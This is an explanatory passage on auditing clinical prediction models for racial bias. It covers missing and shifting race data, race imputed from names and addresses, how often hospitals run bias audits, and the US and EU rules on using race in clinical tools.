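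Gosciak and colleagues measured rates of illness and care but did not test a prediction model. A model's calibration in each group depends on the same observed rates, so the delay in race data would distort calibration too. Some of the delay arose between the practice and the registry, so a practice auditing its own records might have complete data sooner. The researchers warn that a provider could use the delay, deliberately or not, to get a more favorable audit. Race was available for 99.85% of the 2018 patients after three years, so repeating an old audit once the records fill in would reveal any such advantage.

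The study left out the roughly 11% of patients whose race the practices did not record in usable form. The research on 56 institutions that Venkataramani and colleagues cite found that missing entries were especially common among Hispanic patients.

### The same label for different people

Even complete race and ethnicity records may not mean the same thing everywhere. In the survey by Venkataramani and colleagues, 12% of adults answered the old and new federal questions differently, and the changes affected some groups far more than others.

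| Group under the new question | People | Share in the same group under the old questions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 598 | 97% |
| Black | 104 | 90% |
| Hispanic | 154 | 71% |
| Asian | 48 | 65% |
| Native | 22 | 36% |
| Mixed or other | 29 | 69% |

The smallest groups contain too few people for precise rates. A change in the questions used to classify patients can also mislead. If a developer tested a model on Hispanic patients under the old questions and a hospital now audits it under the new one, more than a quarter of the hospital's Hispanic patients might be people the developer would have counted in another group. A difference between the two results could come from the model or from the change in who belongs to the group.

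The earlier example of a clinic that defines White more narrowly than a study does follows a general rule. If the clinic would give another label to a share p of the people whom the study calls White, the rate of illness among its White patients could fall anywhere in a range of width

p / (1 − p),

provided p is smaller than both the illness rate and the share of people without the illness. A mismatch of 10% gives the 11-point range in that example, and one of 5% gives about 5 points. The same limits apply to sensitivity, which is also a rate within a group, if p is the mismatch among people with the outcome.

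When the clinic's categories simply combine the study's categories, the clinic can average the study's rates without this uncertainty. The problem arises when the clinic needs finer categories than the study used. Venkataramani and colleagues illustrate this with 25,500 Asian adults in a national health survey, 9.0% of whom had diabetes. From that figure and the subgroup sizes alone, the rate among Asian Indian adults could be anything from 0% to 41%. Because the survey recorded the subgroups, the researchers could calculate their rates, which after adjustment for age and sex were 11.2% for Asian Indian adults, 10.0% for Filipino adults and 6.4% for Chinese adults.

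A model that predicted 9.0% for every Asian patient would look perfectly calibrated for the category as a whole, but it would overestimate the rate among Chinese adults by about 40% and underestimate it among Asian Indian adults by about 20%.

Researchers could solve the problem by recording race under both the old and new schemes for a time before switching. Without such data, they can narrow the range of possible results by assuming that the groups' rates differ by no more than some amount, but the narrower range is only as credible as that assumption.

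### Estimating race from a name and an address

Auditors who have no race records sometimes impute race. The most common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the racial and ethnic makeup of their neighborhood. Regulators have used it to look for discrimination in lending, because lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages.

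The analyst first looks up the patient's surname in census tables, which give the share of people with that name in each racial group, and then finds what fraction of each group's national population lives in the patient's neighborhood. For each group, the analyst multiplies the two figures, then divides each product by the sum of the products to get probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose the patient lives in a neighborhood of 3,000 White people, 800 Black people and 200 others, in a country with 200 million White people, 40 million Black people and 90 million others.

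| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Residents here per million of the group nationally | 15 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Product | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 37% | 62% | 1% |

Although three-quarters of the neighbors are White, the address raises the estimated probability that the patient is Black, because Black people are a larger share of this neighborhood than of the country. If the same patient moved to a neighborhood with 3,800 White people, 80 Black people and 120 others, that probability would fall to 11%. An analyst who assigns each person the most likely race would then label the patient White.

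A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the patient's first name. Both methods assume that, within a racial group, names are unrelated to where people live. This is often untrue because relatives with the same surname may live near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. BIFSG labeled 81% of them correctly, but its errors were very uneven.

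| Race the voter reported | Voters | Labeled correctly | Labeled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, found a similar problem with BISG, which labeled 28.0% of non-White voters as White in records from three southern states. They withdrew a previously published figure of 41.8% because it came from a different set of records. Their own model, which learns from the letters in a name and from neighborhood data, lowered the rate to 17.8%. They work for the company that developed the model and say it is suitable only for estimates about whole populations. They also cite research showing that BISG often mislabels minority residents of wealthy neighborhoods as White, so its errors are related to income.

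### What imputed race does to a measured gap

A regression-based audit compares groups while holding other factors, such as age, constant. Xin and colleagues prove that if the analyst puts imputed race into the regression, the result for each group becomes a weighted average of the true results for everyone who received that label. For a group j,

measured result for j = sum over all groups k of (share of people labeled j who belong to k) × (true result for k).

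In the North Carolina data, 74% of the voters labeled Black had reported being Black, as had 11% of those labeled White. Suppose a clinical model underestimates risk by 5 points for Black patients and is correct for everyone else. An auditor using labels with these error rates would find an average underestimate of 3.7 points among patients labeled Black and 0.5 among those labeled White. The measured gap would be 3.2 points, so the audit would miss more than a third of the true gap.

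Mixing the groups shrinks the measured gap, but imputed race can also exaggerate it. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices. By self-reported race, prices were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Mixing alone would have reduced that gap to $1.71, but with imputed race it was $3.42. The method is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a neighborhood with many Black residents. Prices were higher in these neighborhoods for other reasons too, so the gap by imputed race included some of those neighborhood differences. After controlling for age, sex and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still about 31% larger with imputed race than with self-reported race.

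Insurance prices are an unusually hard test because in these data they varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, while most health outcomes depend less on address. But a clinical model that uses a deprivation index would have a similar problem, since the patient's address would help determine both the prediction and the patient's inferred race.

Imputed race did somewhat better in the health records. Gosciak and colleagues used it for patients whose race was recorded late, counting each patient in every group in proportion to the imputed probability of belonging to it. The average error in the groups' rates fell for all six outcomes, but the error in the gaps between groups fell significantly for only three. The imputation distinguished Hispanic patients from others very well (AUC 0.94) and American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (0.68).

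Imputed race is therefore most useful for a first screen of a large population to decide where to look more closely. Xin and colleagues would treat the result as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination. An auditor should first check the imputation method on local patients who have reported their race, because its errors vary with a neighborhood's racial makeup and income. Imputed race is a bad basis for decisions about an individual patient, and finding no disparity with it does not show that a model is free of discrimination.

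Asking patients their race is better where the law and their trust allow it. Xin and colleagues describe another option, in which a trusted third party holds the race data and runs the comparison, so the company using the model never sees anyone's race.

### How often anyone checks

Many hospitals do not test their models for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study of more than 2,400 American hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65% of which used AI or predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% (about 29% of all hospitals surveyed) had tested them for bias.

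The figures for the following year are higher. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed American Hospital Association survey data in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. ASTP, the federal health technology office that published the brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Healthcare Dive reports that 74% of the hospitals using it checked for bias and 79% monitored the tools after introducing them. The increase from 44% to 74% may be partly due to a difference in definition, since the earlier figure counts only tests on a hospital's own data.

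When a hospital reports in a survey that it checked a model for bias, the answer is weak evidence, because the check could have been a careful study of thousands of patients or a comparison in which one group had ten cases.

Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built them, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems. Nearly four in five of the hospitals used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Paige Nong, who led the study, warns that small and rural hospitals buy models that developers may have designed for very different patients. These hospitals also have the fewest patients to test on, so many could not run a useful audit alone even with the money and staff.

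In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 highly cited papers on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, such as whether sensitivity was equal across groups. The researchers had expected the newer COVID-19 papers to do better because the metrics were well known by then.

Comparing accuracy by sex or race, for example with the AUC, was fairly common among the 45 papers in the review. The researchers searched only Google Scholar, looked at the first 1,000 results for each disease, and kept highly cited papers from prominent journals, so they may have missed better work.

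Many of the studies could not have stratified their evaluation by race. Only 14 of the heart disease papers and 10 of the COVID-19 papers had data on race or ethnicity, and one COVID-19 paper assumed that all its patients were White. In 13 of the 14 heart disease papers with such data, more than half the participants belonged to a single group. Such a majority does not by itself rule out a stratified evaluation, because a very large study can be mostly White and still include thousands of events in other groups.

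### What an audit has to report

Readers can judge an audit only if it reports the facts that limit its result. Suppose the hospital in the diabetes example found 30 more complications among patients whose race nobody had recorded. Its audit entry for group B might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison planned in advance | Sensitivity in groups A and B at a 10% threshold |
| Patients and complications | 1,000 and 150 |
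| Sensitivity | 56% (48–64), against 70% (65–74) in group A |
| Smallest gap the audit would usually detect | 13 points |
| Source of race data | Patients' own answers to the single federal question, as of the audit date |
| Complications in patients with no recorded race | 30, of which the model caught 18 |
| Possible sensitivity if all 30 were in group B | 47% to 63% |
| How staff confirmed complications | Chart review, plus tests on a random sample from each group |

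The range runs from 47%, if the model caught none of the 30, to 63%, if it caught all of them. Even 63% is below group A's 70%, so the missing records cannot explain the whole gap unless many patients also have the wrong race on file. The model caught 18, so the actual figure would be 57% if all 30 belonged to group B.

An auditor who uses imputed race should report how often the imputation method mislabels each group in the local population. An auditor who looks for the cause of a gap between groups should list the inputs they treated as proxies for race and explain why.

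A conclusion can mislead by claiming more than the data support. The gap of 14 points has an interval of about 5 to 23, so the hospital can say that the model probably catches a smaller share of complications in group B, but not exactly how much smaller. If it had measured the same sensitivity in both groups, it could have said that a gap of more than about 9 points was unlikely, but not that there was no gap. The smaller hospital, with 15 complications in group B, could only say that it did not know whether there was a gap, and that someone would have to test the model on data from several hospitals.

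## What the law requires and which race data governments collect

A hospital whose audit finds a gap between racial groups must decide how to respond, and some of the remedies use race. Two ideas in American civil rights law apply to that decision, and they can conflict.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact means that a rule applied to everyone alike leaves one racial group worse off without a good enough reason. In the earlier diabetes example, the race-blind model caught a smaller share of complications in group B than in group A, which could support a claim of disparate impact. If the hospital then raised every estimate in group B to compensate, two patients with identical test results would get different scores because of their race, which could support a claim of disparate treatment.

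A race-aware model explicitly classifies patients by race, so someone could challenge it without data on its results. That classification is deliberate even if the developers only want more accurate estimates. A race-blind model can be challenged mainly on its results.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, so it covers nearly every American hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs on the same grounds, and also by sex, age and disability.

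### The American rule on clinical tools

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on clinical tools, 45 CFR 92.210, to its Section 1557 regulations in May 2024. The rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), has three paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What a hospital must do | Tools it covers | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Not discriminate through its use of the tools | All | July 2024 |
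| (b) | Make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools | Those with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability | May 2025 |
| (c) | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | Each tool identified under (b) | May 2025 |

HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) gives the department's reasons and definitions. Its definition of a tool covers paper flowcharts, risk calculators, AI systems and software that helps insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. Software for billing, scheduling or staffing counts only if it affects clinical decisions.

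The rule does not forbid race as an input. HHS calls race "highly suspect" and expects age to be clinically justified more often. A hospital that still used the race-adjusted kidney equation could comply by switching to the 2021 refit, and HHS suggests that it could also make sure staff follow proper protocols when they use the old one. Some commenters wanted HHS to require specific steps, such as neutralizing a suspect input by giving everyone the value for the largest group in the training data, much as some hospitals had done with the kidney equation. HHS declined to require any particular step.

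HHS may consider a hospital's size, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer disclosed and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. It also lists sources from which a hospital could learn of a risk, including medical journals, news reports and its own earlier proposal. That proposal named race-based tools in nearly the same specialties as the 2020 article by Vyas and colleagues, so a hospital could hardly claim not to know about those tools. HHS did not adopt a commenter's request to protect hospitals that use a tool as intended. It also decided not to require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use, although it considers telling them good practice.

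### Proxies and ZIP codes

Hospitals do not have to identify a race-blind model on the basis of race, because none of its inputs measures race directly. HHS reasons that there are too many indirect measures of race for hospitals to find every tool that uses one, so it asks them only to be cautious with tools known to do so. The general ban in paragraph (a) still applies, because HHS holds that Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by proxy. A hospital could therefore, in principle, break the law by using a race-blind model with strong proxies for race, even though it had no duty to look for them.

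HHS does not mention ZIP codes in its discussion of clinical tools. Its reasoning implies that an address or a deprivation index would be an indirect measure of race, which hospitals need not search for. The Social Vulnerability Index is harder to classify because it counts an area's minority residents, although it does not measure the patient's own race.

The rule's wording may cover some models that don't use race. Almost every clinical model uses age or sex, so hospitals have to identify almost all of them. Paragraph (c) then requires efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, and it doesn't limit these to discrimination by age or sex. Read literally, the rule requires a hospital that identifies PREVENT because it uses age to also consider whether PREVENT disadvantages a racial group. HHS seems to have intended something narrower, since it says the effort may vary with the input and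 that a hospital may be able to justify using age on clinical grounds.

The rule on clinical tools is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 regulations, but only so far as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Those parts do not include the rule on clinical tools, and HHS confirmed in a June 2026 Federal Register notice that everything else remains in force.

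### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was removing disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The department argues that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old regulations encouraged organizations to balance numbers by race to avoid trouble with regulators. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The department also cited constitutional doubts, confusion and compliance costs, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people.

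The change followed an April 2025 executive order and a similar rule that the Justice Department (2025) issued that December. Its main legal support is the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. The Commerce Department's parallel rule (Federal Register, 2026) quotes the Court as calling it "beyond dispute" that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

Sara Rosenbaum, an emerita professor of health law, objected to the Justice Department's version, and the objections apply equally to the HHS rule. Rosenbaum (2026) points out that the statute bars "discrimination" without saying that it must be intentional. The government's first regulations, written soon after the law passed, also covered unequal effects. Rosenbaum argues that Congress meant to go further than the Constitution, which bars only intentional discrimination, because federal health and welfare programs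 could exclude people through rules that looked neutral. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program says the change leaves "a profound enforcement gap" and complains that the public had no chance to comment. HHS also issued its rule without a comment period.

In *Sandoval* (2001), the Court read the statute's own ban as covering only intentional discrimination. It left the regulations on unequal effects in place but ruled that private individuals could not sue under them. After that, only the federal government could enforce the regulations, and HHS has now stopped doing so.

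Unequal results can still be evidence of intentional discrimination. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities along with other evidence when it investigates, and the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) notes that the Justice Department's rule allows the same. An audit that found a large gap might therefore matter if a hospital ignored it for years. But ignoring an audit is far from proof of intent, and most hospitals with a faulty race-blind model did not mean to harm anyone.

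The change's effect on Section 1557 is less clear. LeadingAge says the change is limited to Title VI, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557 too. But Section 1557 borrows its enforcement procedures from Title VI and other older laws, and the same HHS office enforces both. That office has decided that unequal effects alone do not violate Title VI, so it seems unlikely to act against a race-blind model solely because its results are unequal, even if paragraph (a) might allow it.

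In practice, the two laws make leaving race out the legally safer choice, regardless of which model gives patients better estimates. A hospital that uses a race-aware model must identify the model, try to reduce the risk of discrimination and be ready for a claim of disparate treatment. A hospital whose race-blind model misses more illness in one group faces much less legal pressure.

HHS also removed a provision that had let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. Dorsey & Whitney warns that the Justice Department's explanation of its own rule suggests such efforts could now create liability. In its advice for polar decisions, the GUIDE panel would include race in a model for a diabetes prevention program partly to give Black patients more of the places, and stating that purpose in writing would now be risky.

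### What software companies must disclose

To follow the rule on clinical tools, a hospital needs to know what is in them. HHS does not require hospitals to get training data or other details from developers when they buy a tool. If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses race, it should check public sources or ask the developer. In 2024, HHS expected much of this information to become available through a separate rule on health record software.

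That rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies record systems. Since January 2025, companies supplying predictive tools in certified software have had to make 31 facts about each tool available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health care AI, lists some of these facts, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Companies also had to manage the tools' risks.

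ONC has decided to end both requirements. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the AI disclosure requirements. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final version of October 26, 2026 removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. It still removes the AI disclosure requirements, effective December 28, 2026.

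ONC says that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures, and some replied that they were meant for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools. This is a strong reply, since the doctors treating patients don't decide whether to buy a model. But hospitals can ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Runquist recommends. Large systems will probably get them, but small hospitals, which often take whatever models come with their record software, have less power to insist.

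ONC also argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA does not review many of the tools in record systems as medical devices, so Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule is left to cover them. But when HHS wrote that rule, it described ONC's disclosures as a way for hospitals to learn whether a tool used race. One fact HHS may weigh against a hospital is that the developer had warned of possible discrimination. With fewer disclosures, hospitals will know less about their tools, and HHS will find it harder to show that a hospital should have known about possible discrimination.

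### Medicare's race data and the dialysis ratings

In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms, including the one that records when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used the race and ethnicity answers on that form, along with many other social and medical facts, to rate dialysis centers on how many of their patients die. Patients use the ratings to choose a center, and doctors use them to decide where to refer patients.

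Such a rating compares the deaths at a center with the number expected for patients like its own. The example below uses invented figures for two centers with 100 patients each. Suppose the expected death rate is 15% for Black patients and 20% for other patients with the same medical history, and 30% of patients nationally are Black. Without race, the formula predicts a rate of 18.5% for all of them.

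| | Center with 80 Black patients | Center with 5 Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 18 | 20 |
| Expected deaths, with race | 16.0 | 19.75 |
| Actual ÷ expected, with race | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Expected deaths, without race | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Actual ÷ expected, without race | 0.97 | 1.08 |

Removing race from the formula moves the first center from more deaths than expected to fewer than expected and worsens the second center's rating, even though neither center has changed its care.

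Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study in which Kalli Koukounas Green, Amal Trivedi and colleagues tested how large this effect might be. They used data from 2017 to 2020 to rate 6,895 dialysis centers with and without race and ethnicity. When race was left out, 27% of the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of the centers with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centers with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centers serving more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared.

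These results imply that the formula with race predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients. If it had predicted more deaths, removing race would have made the centers that serve Black patients look worse.

The new ratings would arguably be fairer. The old formula held centers with many Black patients to a stricter standard, and those centers often serve people whose poverty raises their risk in ways the formula may not fully capture. A center with a poor rating can lose referrals, which is a penalty for treating these patients if their circumstances caused the rating.

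The other reading is that the change would hide worse care. If Black patients on dialysis usually live longer than others with the same medical history, then at a center where they die at the average rate, some would have survived at another center. The old formula revealed this, but the new one would count those deaths as normal. As Koukounas Green points out, a patient might choose a center for its improved rating without knowing that only the calculation had changed.

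The simulation cannot be used to tell which reading is right, because it shows how ratings change and not why patients died. Researchers could make progress by comparing the centers on measures they control more directly, such as infections or whether patients receive enough dialysis. If centers whose ratings improved when race was left out did badly on those measures, the second reading would look right. The percentages may also change in practice, since the data are several years old and Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

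Whichever reading is right, Medicare could have kept collecting race after removing it from the formula, and researchers could then have kept rating centers both ways. Medicare still has the earlier answers for people who began treatment before the change, but the share of patients whose race is missing from this source will grow each year as new patients start. Auditors could look for other records or estimate race from names and addresses, which introduces errors. Trivedi warns that changes in data collection affect "our ability to understand public health trends and measure clinical performance".

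Rosenbaum says the Justice Department, in its rule, questions whether the government may validly classify people by race at all, which casts doubt on the future of official race data. Yet HHS intends to use statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it cannot calculate racial disparities without data on race.

### The European Union

European Union law restricts race data more tightly in general but makes an explicit exception for finding bias in AI. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a permission for developers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices. They may exceptionally use such data as far as is strictly necessary to detect and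 correct bias, on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the developer documents it.
- The developer does not pass the data to anyone else or let others see them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
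- The developer's records explain why the data were strictly necessary.

Under these terms, a developer could test a race-blind model separately in each ethnic group, as people who want race used only for audits recommend. The permission does not cover using race as an input when doctors apply the model to patients, so the developer of a European version of QRISK would need another legal basis to include ethnicity as an input.

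Some of the conditions would make good audits harder. Small hospitals need to combine their data to have enough patients in each group, but the ban on sharing seems to rule this out under Article 10(5). The ban also seems to prevent a trusted third party from holding the race data for the developer. The deletion requirement protects patients, but a developer who wants to repeat the audit after two years of use may have to collect the data again.

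The 2024 text gives this permission to developers, not to the hospitals that use their products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to a new Article 4a and extending it to organizations that use AI systems and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. Anyone planning an audit should check the current consolidated Act before relying on the 2024 wording.

Even if the law lets developers use ethnicity data, they can audit a model by ethnicity only where someone has asked patients about it. Even in England, which is now outside the EU, many of the records used for QRISK3 did not include ethnicity.
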